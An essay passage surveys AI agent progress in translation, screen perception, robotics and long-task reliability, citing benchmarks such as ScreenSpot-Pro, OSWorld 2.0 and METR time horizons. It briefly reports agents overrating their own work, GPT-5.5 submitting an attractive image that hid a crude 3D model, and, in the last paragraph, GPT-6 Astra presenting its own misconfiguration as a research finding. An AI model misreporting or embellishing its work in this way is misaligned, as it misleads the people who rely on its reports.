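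Products such as Google Meet and Apple's AirPods now offer live speech translation. In November 2025, Google's researchers reported that their model produced spoken translation about two seconds behind the speaker. Older systems, which chained separate programs for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis, lagged by four to five seconds.

A short delay can make a translation less accurate. At 2.5 words a second, the German speaker in the earlier example says "ab" 3.2 seconds after "sage". A system that always stays two seconds behind must choose between "I'm cancelling" and "I'm confirming" before it hears "ab". It can guess from context, as interpreters do, or wait longer for such sentences. A delay figure therefore means little without an error rate for the same speech, and an average can obscure the sentences in which the system waited or guessed wrong.

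Speech is harder to translate even without time pressure. In WMT's 2025 test, systems received video clips with automatic transcripts, and raters checked the translations against the video. In Estonian, the best system scored 71 for speech and 83 for news. Kocmi and colleagues think transcript errors probably caused the gap.

An agent that phones the practice itself can avoid the delay. It can speak German to the receptionist, then tell the user in English what it and the receptionist agreed. Only the user's request and the agent's report need translating, and neither has to be translated while someone is still mid-sentence.

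### Translating on someone's behalf

A translation can be correct and still fail its readers. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone on an American public notice that began "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies". Her colleague from Mexico City thought the image would seem bizarre to Spanish speakers, for whom the toy isn't iconic, and Livingstone recalls that they wrote "toys" instead. When she tried ChatGPT in 2025, it translated the ducks literally. The grammar was fine, but the image didn't suit the notice's purpose, which was to make people care about water.

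Tone also depends on who is speaking to whom. German has a formal and an informal "you", and an agent writing to a doctor's practice should normally use the formal one. In 2026, WMT began giving systems instructions about formality, vocabulary and file format, and counted failures to follow them as translation errors. Models still do worse with several instructions than with one. In *Hy-MT3*, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91 on texts with a single instruction and 85 on texts with several, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87 and 76.

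Specialist vocabulary is another weak point. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) summarises a competition on English–Turkish scientific texts. After extra training, a small model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 at correcting whole translations. But the models remained well behind human experts at using the terms that experts had prescribed.

Sometimes the right move is to ask the user. If someone says on a Wednesday that they want an appointment "next Friday", they may mean in two days or in nine, and a German sentence with a date in it has to settle on one. Asking makes sense when

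(chance of guessing wrong) × (cost of a mistake) > (cost of asking)

If an agent has a 20% chance of making a mistake that would lose the user an hour, guessing loses 12 minutes on average. Asking a question takes one minute, so the agent should ask. This rule requires a good estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong. Translated text doesn't train models to make that estimate well, because it contains finished translations and almost never the questions the translator asked along the way. More of the same text wouldn't solve this problem, but rewards based on the outcome, as Silver and Sutton propose, might help.

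### Testing whether scale is enough

A direct test would be to train one simple model design at several sizes, with and without extra text in languages such as Ladin and Maasai. Native speakers whose judgments agree would then rate translations of whole documents. If the largest models did well without the extra text, transfer through scale would be enough to serve small languages. If they fell far short of small models that had the text, as in Tencent's results, people would have to collect that text, and for some languages they would first have to write most of it.

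For errands, the outcome is a better measure than the translation itself. Researchers could give agents ambiguous requests and count how often the practice books the appointment the user meant. They could test two versions of each model, one that can ask questions and one that has to guess. If larger models asked at the right moments without special training, that would be good evidence for scale. If they translated fluently but still booked the wrong Friday, that would support Silver and Sutton's case for learning from consequences.

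## Perception: screens, images and the physical world

An agent that knows which Friday the user means still has to find that date on the screen. Vision was the one case of the four in Sutton's essay in which the winning networks kept some assumptions about images, so it is a good test of how far data can replace built-in structure.

### Learning to see with fewer assumptions

Until about 2012, most image recognition programs used features that researchers had designed, such as counts of how many edges ran in each direction in each part of a picture. Training adjusted only the last step, from those features to a label. Then Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs and let it learn its own features. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, which had 1,000 categories, the network's five best guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the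 time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years, nearly every competitor had switched to learned features.

Their network was convolutional, meaning it slid small filters across the whole picture. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. It also leaves far fewer weights to learn. A 3-by-3-pixel filter needs nine weights per colour, whereas connecting every pixel of a 224-by-224 picture to every pixel of an output of the same size would take about 2.5 billion.

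In 2020, Google researchers dropped most of that structure. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each patch as a token. The model even has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours. With 1.3 million training pictures, it did worse than convolutional networks. After pre-training on about 300 million, it did slightly better, scoring 88.6% on ImageNet against 87.5%, with about a quarter of the computing.

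The assumptions built into convolutional networks helped a lot when training pictures were scarce and much less when they were plentiful. They did no harm, since a DeepMind team found in 2023 that convolutional networks matched vision transformers when trained with similar amounts of data and computing. For an agent, the main advantage of splitting pictures into patches is that one transformer can take in text and pictures as a single sequence, as Gato did. OpenAI's *Evaluating Grounded Spatial Reasoning with GPT-5.5* (2026) describes a similar change in whole systems. Older systems split a spatial task into steps such as detecting objects and outlining regions, while a general model can attempt more of the task directly.

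### From a screenshot to a click

The harness usually shrinks a screenshot to a size the model accepts. An encoder turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, which the model processes along with the words of the user's request. The model then outputs a position as ordinary text, and the harness scales it back up. If the harness halved the screenshot's width and height and the model outputs "705, 106", the pointer goes to 1,410 pixels across and 212 down.

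Researchers call the skill of locating a screen element from its description grounding. Developers train it with pairs of descriptions and positions, which are easy to collect because a browser stores the position of every button it draws.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a hard test of grounding in professional software such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. People with at least five years' experience of a program took screenshots during their normal work, wrote an instruction for each and drew a box around the right target. The test has 1,581 instructions, and an answer is correct if the click lands inside the box. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives the same rule for grounding tests in general.

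The targets cover 0.07% of the screen on average, compared with 2.01% in an earlier test, so a random click would hit the target about once in 1,400 tries. *FocusUI* (2026) reports an average screenshot size of 3,267 by 1,727 pixels, so a square target of average area is about 63 pixels wide. One of the models that Li and colleagues tested accepts images of only 448 by 448 pixels. Shrinking the screenshot to that size would leave the target about 9 pixels wide, narrower than a single patch.

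The best model scored 18.9%. Li and colleagues then wrote software that raised its score to 48.1% without further training. GPT-4o predicts where the target is likely to be, for instance that a "new" button is probably near "delete", and the software crops the picture to that area before the smaller model searches again. Halving the picture's width and height twice increases the target's share of it from 0.07% to about 1.1%.

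Later systems learned to do more of this themselves:

| System | Year | Zooming | Score on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2025 | no | 18.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B with GPT-4o | 2025 | yes | 48.1% |
| GUI-Spotlight | 2025 | yes | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | no tools | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | no tools | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | no tools | 92.7% |

*GUI-Spotlight* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to zoom repeatedly. Training took 18,500 examples, compared with about 10 million for one rival of the same size, so a good search procedure greatly reduced the data needed.

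The last three scores, which OpenAI published, are for models working without tools. GPT-6 Astra missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets, compared with about 365 for Sol. In early 2025 the software around the model had added 29 points. By September 2026 the model alone scored far higher than that combination, so this harness technique had clearly become much less necessary.

Why the models improved is less clear. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so part of Astra's lead could come from using more computation to answer. Targeted training probably helped too. VentureBeat reports that Google's score rose from 11.4% to 72.7% with Gemini 3 Pro, while scores on most other visual tests rose only modestly. Increasing model size alone would be unlikely to improve one skill so much more than the rest.

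### A good pointer can still be a poor agent

A model that is better at pointing to items on a screen can be worse at using a computer, as a comparison by Qwen, Alibaba's model team, shows. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a pointing test, and 66.3% on OSWorld-Verified, a checked version of the desktop benchmark. Qwen's own Qwen3-VL-235B scored 62.0% and 38.1%. One likely reason is that the screenshots in a grounding test drawn from OSWorld are no larger than 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so an agent can complete OSWorld tasks without being able to hit the tiny icons of professional software.

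Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 recorded failures and judged 122 to be the agent's fault. Only nine of these came from choosing the wrong place or control. In 36, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept displaying "No Results".

That last kind of failure may be partly perceptual. The agent may have missed that the screen hadn't changed, or noticed but had no better plan. The recordings came from older agents, and the reviewers often disagreed about causes, so the shares are rough estimates. Still, they suggest that pointing was already a minor problem for agents much worse at it than Astra.

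Every instruction in ScreenSpot-Pro has exactly one target, so the benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent can recognise that a target is missing. A booking agent needs this ability because there may be no free slot on Tuesday, and the page can change between the screenshot and the click. *FocusUI* describes a test based on OSWorld that does include cases where the right response is to refuse.

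### Circles, lines and three-year-olds

Finding a labeled button is partly reading, which models learned early. They were much worse at perceiving simple shapes. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) gave four leading models seven tasks, such as counting how often two lines cross or judging whether two circles overlap. The models averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing. They correctly counted the rows and columns of a grid, the layout calendars use, only 47% of the time.

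The researchers also looked for the cause in two small open models. They trained a very simple classifier on the output of each model's image encoder, and it was right more than 99% of the time on two of the tasks. The encoders had therefore captured the shapes, but the language part of each model failed to use that information to answer correctly. Models that reasoned at length did no better.

By early 2026 this weakness had mostly gone. Qwen reported test scores of 79.5% for Qwen3-VL-235B and about 97% for each of three Qwen3.5 models, with 27, 35 and 122 billion parameters. The older model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. Size can't explain the improvement, because the three newer models scored almost the same. Better training is the likely explanation, and developers had known about this test for well over a year.

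A newer test, *BabyVision* (2026), measures visual abilities that children develop before they can talk. In a comparison by Alibaba Cloud, Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.2% on MMMU, a set of expert-level questions with pictures, but 49.7% on BabyVision. MMMU partly rewards subject knowledge, and *BabyVision* cites a finding that a model could score 42.9% on MMMU without the pictures. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, most of the models scored below the average three-year-old on a short version of BabyVision. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below typical six-year-olds.

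*KidVis* (2026), which compared 20 models with children of six and seven, reports a "Scaling Law Paradox", in which more parameters fail to bring linear improvements in basic perception. But scaling laws are power laws, which predict smaller gains from each added parameter, not linear improvements. Qwen3.5's score on BabyVision without running code rose from 34.5% with 122 billion parameters to 43.3% with 397 billion. Letting the larger model run code added 9 points, which is evidence that tools matter.

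These scores describe models from around the start of 2026, and at least one kind of visual test has changed a lot since then.

### Drawing a flat from its photographs

A user might ask an agent to find a flat where nobody has to walk through the kitchen to reach the bedroom, when the listing has twenty photographs and no floor plan. The photographs are of a familiar kind, but the agent has to work out from them how the rooms fit together. *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability.

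In the current version, which Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* describes, an agent works through 50 apartments and can keep notes from one to the next. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect:

overlap = connections in both plans / connections in either plan

Suppose a real flat has doors from the hall to the kitchen, bedroom and bathroom, and from the kitchen to the living room. An agent draws the first three correctly but connects the living room to the bedroom. Three connections appear in both plans and five appear in at least one, so the overlap is 0.6. The rest of the score covers details such as the number of rooms and doors. A fixed program does the scoring, with no AI judge, according to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*. A random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

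Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human testers, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.497. GPT-5.5, which was one of the leaders when Andon Labs released this version in May, scored 0.362. Even weaker models usually counted the rooms correctly, but inferring the doors was harder.

The tie with people is only approximate, because the human testers tried 12 of the 50 apartments. Matching people also doesn't make the plans dependable, since people found the task hard too. The score counts a mirror image of the right plan as correct, which would be good enough for choosing an apartment but would make a robot turn left where it should turn right.

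Within each company's current range, the models that cost more tend to score higher. Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Sol (0.369) and GPT-6 Luna (0.312). But Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 (0.330) scored higher than the previous generation's much larger Opus 5 (0.304). The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so these results don't measure the effect of scaling, but whatever changed between the generations affected scores at least as much as the difference in size.

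Some of the difficulty remains even without images. *FloorplanQA* gave language models room layouts as structured text. The models handled shallow questions but often broke physical constraints, for example when placing objects or finding a path.

Video understanding was fairly good by early 2026, at least on questions with a fixed set of answers. In Qwen's comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.7% on a general video test without subtitles and 76.2% on one with very long videos. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81.4% and 57.3%, yet it had the highest OSWorld-Verified score in the same table. Agents that work from still screenshots don't seem to need strong video understanding, but a kitchen robot would need it.

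### How much robots have to learn from

The clearest scaling law for robots relates performance to the variety of the training data. In 2024, Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues taught robot arms to imitate people at jobs such as pouring water, then tested them in new places with new objects. Performance rose roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data, while more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Using this result, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train robots on two further tasks, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in unfamiliar places. This is encouraging for training robots on single tasks, but a household robot would have to do thousands of them.

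In November 2025, the company Generalist reported a power law for a general robot model. It had 270,000 hours of recordings of robots and people handling objects and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. Its smallest models, with about a billion parameters, stopped improving as data was added, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. Baidu's small speech models had similarly levelled off years earlier. Generalist sells this technology, and part of its evidence is lower error in predicting actions, which doesn't guarantee that a robot will put a cup down safely.

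Text is far more plentiful than robot recordings. Reading Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens at 250 words a minute would take about 750 million hours, or 85,000 years. Generalist's 270,000 hours of recordings come to 31 years, almost 3,000 times less. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, made a similar calculation in 2025 and called the result a 100,000-year data gap. Robot recordings hold far more raw data per hour, but much of it is repetition, as with LeCun's four-year-old.

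Developers therefore try to use data they already have. V-JEPA 2 needed little robot data because it had first learned from internet video. Google's newest robot models build on a language model instead. According to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the spatial reasoning model is a tuned version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the family can now control a humanoid's legs as well as its upper body. An earlier spatial reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, did no better than chance on Blueprint-Bench 2. Specialising in robots evidently didn't give it a general sense of space, although it is also older than the top-scoring models.

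### What still goes unseen

Perception is no longer the main limit on agents doing ordinary errands on a screen. They can find small buttons. Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026) report that the best agents match human accuracy at answering questions about documents, though they still can't be relied on to know when to stop searching. Models are also getting better at reading dense notation. On a test of transcribing printed string quartets, OpenAI's models improved from 0.19 with Sol to 0.84 with Astra, where 1 would be a perfect copy.

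Photographs of real things are harder. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* found that Fable 5 got 50 of 67 tasks right in a set that included counting objects and spotting defects. The set is too small for its rank of tenth to mean much, but an agent that misjudged one photograph in four could not safely file an insurance claim. On *AgentVista*, which combines realistic pictures with long searches and tool use, Gemini 3 Pro completed only 27.3% of the tasks. Low scores on such tests reflect errors in both vision and planning. In November, *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026) announced a Google benchmark that also tests reasoning and vision together.

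Researchers could separate failures of perception from other failures by giving an agent each task twice, once with only screenshots and once with an added list of everything visible and its state, such as "Tuesday 9:40, greyed out" or "page unchanged since last click". A person would check the list. The tasks should include missing buttons, full calendars and flats with no floor plan. If an agent that kept clicking "ALL RESULTS" tried something else when given the list, it had failed to take in the page. If it kept clicking, better vision wouldn't have helped. The same comparison would work for a robot arm, with sensors supplying the exact position of every object. An arm that still dropped the cup would need better control or a sense of touch more than additional images.

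## Whether errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent that misreads a date early in a long task may carry on for an hour before anyone notices. LeCun has argued that such errors compound, so models that generate one token at a time must fail if the output is long enough.

In talks he gave in 2023, he supposed that each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the range of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. The same reasoning applies to an agent's clicks. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one bad step ruins the job, then

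chance of success = p^n

According to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a paper from XLANG Lab and collaborators about a benchmark of long computer jobs, Claude Opus 4.7 made 318 tool calls per task on average. A tool call is a request from the model to the harness, such as a click or a command. For 318 steps the formula gives:

| Success per step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 20% |
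| 99.78% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 73% |

If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish about one in 25 tasks that take 320 steps. LeCun described this accumulation of errors on a slide as "not fixable" without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that the agent can't undo any of them. These assumptions fit text badly, because several wordings are usually acceptable and a model can correct a wrong sentence in the next one. The long proofs that models produced in 2026 are also hard to reconcile with the argument, because a single invalid step can ruin a proof. The argument is stronger for actions, because some of them, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

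### Adding repair

Suppose the agent still makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do harm. Then

chance of success = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^318

If the agent repairs half of its mistakes, it finishes 20% of jobs. If it repairs 78%, it finishes half of them, and if it repairs 90%, it finishes 73%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the length of the job, but more slowly.

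Regular checks can do much better than that. An agent could split the job into 32 blocks of about ten steps, check the result of each block, and redo any block that is wrong. If the checks are always accurate and the first attempt at a block succeeds about 90% of the time, allowing up to three attempts per block raises the share of jobs finished from 4% to 97%, with only about 10% more steps.

On most errands, an agent can check or undo only some of its steps. It can look at the calendar to see whether an appointment is there, but it may have no way to check that it understood the user's request, and it can't start again after paying a deposit. Over a long task, an agent that makes errors on 1% of steps is almost certain to fail or almost certain to succeed, depending on what it can check and undo. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a job the agent can manage.

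### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues worked the formula in the other direction in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They asked how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run drops to one half. With no repair, the answer is

number of steps = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a single-step benchmark could therefore let a model handle tasks ten times as long. Supporters of scaling can use this to argue that small gains on short tests justify a lot of computing.

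The researchers then tested whether p stays constant. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, and told it on every turn which words' numbers to look up and add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Small models were nearly perfect on the first turn but soon made mistakes, while larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the more likely the model was to get the next one wrong. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the earlier answers were all right, so the length of the conversation accounted for part of the decline.

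Larger models were still affected by their own earlier errors, but models trained to reason before each answer largely weren't. With reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. This supports scaling in the broad sense much better than in the narrow one. However, adding numbers from a list is a very well-defined task, and an agent that misunderstands a visa form may reason at length from that mistake.

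In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that a system trained only to imitate good behaviour can do much worse than its error rate suggests, because its first mistake takes it into situations that no example covered. With an error rate of 0.1% per step over 318 steps, an agent that always gets back on course makes about 0.3 bad steps on average, while one that never recovers from its first mistake spends about 46 steps off course. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the system on situations it had got itself into. Reinforcement learning also does this, since the agent makes its own mistakes during training and earns more reward when it recovers.

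### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures length by how long a task takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to models and fitted a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as t grows. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

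The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler curve that year. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each further minute of the task, its success has a half-life, like a radioactive element:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps, and under it the length of task an agent can manage falls sharply as the required reliability rises. An agent with a one-hour horizon would manage tasks of about 19 minutes at 80% reliability, but only 52 seconds at 99%. Ord found that this fitted METR's early data fairly well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's figure was 15. People's success fell more slowly as tasks got longer, and he suggested that this may be because they are better at correcting their mistakes.

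Later models fit the constant-hazard rule less well. In November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Under the rule, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. The model failed more of the short tasks than the rule predicts, and fewer of the long ones.

One explanation is that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its jobs and 98.1% on the other half, for an average of 99%. If it got 99% of steps right on every job, it would finish 4% of 318-step jobs. With the uneven rates, it would finish 73% of the easier half and almost none of the harder half, or about 36% overall. An agent like this can do well on many long jobs and still fail on short ones of a kind it handles less reliably.

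METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide partly because the test contained few tasks long enough to make the model fail. According to Todd, models reached an 80% horizon of three hours in April. By Ord's rule, the corresponding 99% horizon would be eight minutes.

Software is also where agents do best. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) cites METR's finding that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. A five-hour horizon in software would correspond to three to eight minutes on those tasks. But the shorter horizons were growing about as fast, doubling roughly twice a year.

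### From two-minute tasks to an afternoon's work

OSWorld, released in 2024, has 369 desktop tasks. The best model at the time completed 12% of them, and people completed 72%. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the checked version, OSWorld-Verified. But the median task takes a person about two minutes, and tasks seldom involve more than one or two programs.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which would take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial in a PDF, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, and recover an employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the task. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent is supposed to ask the user about it before submitting the claim.

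The benchmark uses copies of 31 websites, so the pages stay the same from one test to the next. A simulated user answers questions from a limited set of facts. A program checks the final result against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, with AI judges responsible for 11.5% of the total score. Binary completion counts only tasks with every checkpoint met, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met.

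In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 came first, fully completing 20.6% of tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13% and used less than a fifth as much text as Claude. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of published results, lists the same 13% for GPT-5.5 at limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, so running out of steps does not explain its lower score.

These agents could mostly click and type correctly. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, they lost track of the user's constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked and skipped the final check. They did worst when they had to work out something that no screen showed, such as which of two conflicting records was current. They used less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own errors, so r in the repair formula was probably low.

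The results don't follow p^n well. A median task in the new benchmark is about 48 times as long as one in the old. If it were just 48 short tasks in a row, Opus 4.8 would succeed with probability 0.835^48, or less than once in 5,000 attempts. It completed one in five. Similarly, if a task had 27 checkpoints and the model met each one 54.8% of the time, independently of the rest, it would complete about one task in 11 million. The failures must bunch together in particular tasks, perhaps because some tasks are much harder or because one dropped constraint spoils many checkpoints at once.

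Within the benchmark, the rate of full completion fell towards zero on the longest workflows, while partial scores stayed high. A longer workflow gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can leave the task incomplete. But tasks that people found easy were often hard for agents, which is another reason to doubt that the time a task takes a person measures its difficulty for an agent.

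A small team of trained annotators, who learned the relevant work from tutorials, documentation and online discussions, wrote about 90% of the tasks. The tasks are more realistic than those in most benchmarks, but people who do this work for a living wrote few of them.

### Scores since June

Reported scores have risen quickly. The figures below come from the leaderboard that Steel.dev keeps.

| System | Tested by | Version of the test | Partial score | Binary completion |
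|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | benchmark's creators | original | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | not stated | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | not stated | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | August, offline tasks only | 69.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August, offline tasks only | 72.6% | not reported |
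| Sai | Simular | not stated | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August, with changed tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

Fable 5.1 scored five points higher than Astra, but the scores are hard to compare because the companies tested and reported their models differently. Anthropic changed some tasks and how it graded them, while OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI also reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort, and Google reports the best of three runs.

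In tests by several groups, Claude Opus 5 has partial scores of 68.3%, 70.2% and 70.6%, and Sol has scores from 62.6% to 65.7%. Differences of two or three points can therefore come from the set-up alone. The effect of Anthropic's changes is unknown and could be larger. Snorkel's two results are the safest pair to compare, and they suggest that Opus 5 is better than Sol. The rise from Opus 4.8's 20.6% to about 30% also looks too large to come from the set-up alone, since three models from different companies came close to that level or passed it.

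The two metrics can also rank agents differently. Sai, an agent made by Simular, a company that helped create the benchmark, had a higher partial score than Snorkel measured for Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks. On the tasks it didn't complete, Sai met about 62% of the checkpoints, compared with 54% for Opus 5. It cost $15.70 per task. Simular describes Sai as neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit symbols of the kind Marcus recommends. Without a test of the same underlying model on its own, there is no way to know what the symbols contributed.

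Which metric matters more depends on the task. A draft itinerary with one wrong restaurant is still useful, but a visa application with one wrong passport digit may be worse than no application, because the user will probably assume it is correct.

Agents are also getting faster. In OpenAI's simulations of response times, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Developers could use the time saved for more checks.

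Recent gains may come partly from fewer failures that end a run. In a November test on coding, reported in *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026), the newer model passed 71% of 26 hard tasks and the older one 53%, as "mid-run terminal failures" nearly disappeared. Under the p^n formula, removing a few such failures can greatly raise the completion rate on long tasks. However, the difference between the two models is only about five tasks.

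### When longer jobs are no harder

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. People compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, or from 6 to about 38 of the index's 240 projects, in under eight months.

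The agents' software changed along with the models. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a "worker-critic loop", in which one agent does the work and another inspects it as a demanding client would, opening the files and comparing them with the client's brief. The worker revises until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. In effect, the loop raises r from outside. The Center for AI Safety found it especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

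Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% with a budget of $150 per project, while Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with $50. Fable 5 costs more per token, so the larger budget didn't buy three times as many tokens. Nobody has published a run without the critic, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the loop.

A critic can correct only the errors it detects. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. But it accepted 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it. Agents lack those skills, so a critic built on the same kind of AI model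 as the worker will miss some of the worker's worst errors.

On this index, agents' success didn't fall on tasks that take people longer, and if anything it rose slightly. If success had a half-life measured in human hours, it would have fallen. The Center for AI Safety points out that transcribing music can be quick for a professional but remains out of reach for agents, whereas agents finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. There were so few successes across the different task lengths that a modest decline could be hard to detect, though a steep one should have been visible.

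This seems to conflict with OSWorld 2.0, where agents almost never completed the longest tasks. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because a client can accept a good animation with a small flaw, while a single missed checkpoint fails a task in OSWorld 2.0. Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 also tend to involve more of the same kind of work, with more records to keep consistent, while a long freelance project may be a different kind of work from a short one.

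Games show the effect of room for error more cleanly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which models play Slay the Spire, a long strategy game, by clicking on the screen without help. Within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. At the hardest setting Astra won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, while top human players win about 85%. Both settings require long sequences of decisions, but a poor choice that a player could survive at the basic difficulty often loses the game at the hardest.

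Agents have also begun to complete whole simulated workdays. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of 56 nine-hour days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Of the 18 models tested, 13 completed fewer than 20%. A brief news story provides little evidence of how strict the test was, but the models' results differed widely on days of the same length, so length can't be the whole difficulty.

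### Would an employer accept the work?

Agents' Last Exam is meant to cover work across the whole economy. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 59.3%, Claude Opus 5 at 55.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 53.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether these scores count only completed tasks or include partial credit, so they shouldn't be compared with the binary results from OSWorld 2.0.

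Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing the test's fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They would rather test the fields where the strongest models are worth their price, such as chip design and law, and have released a rival benchmark that does so. They may be right about how to judge the strongest models, but their benchmark leaves out government and real estate, which a personal agent has to deal with when its user renews a permit or looks for a flat.

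In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, then made one attempt without help. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but say they would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

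One of the failures shows how an error can grow. In a small experiment on other models, Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Its later steps were reasonable only if the limit was right, and a person who saw so many empty answers would probably have gone back to check it.

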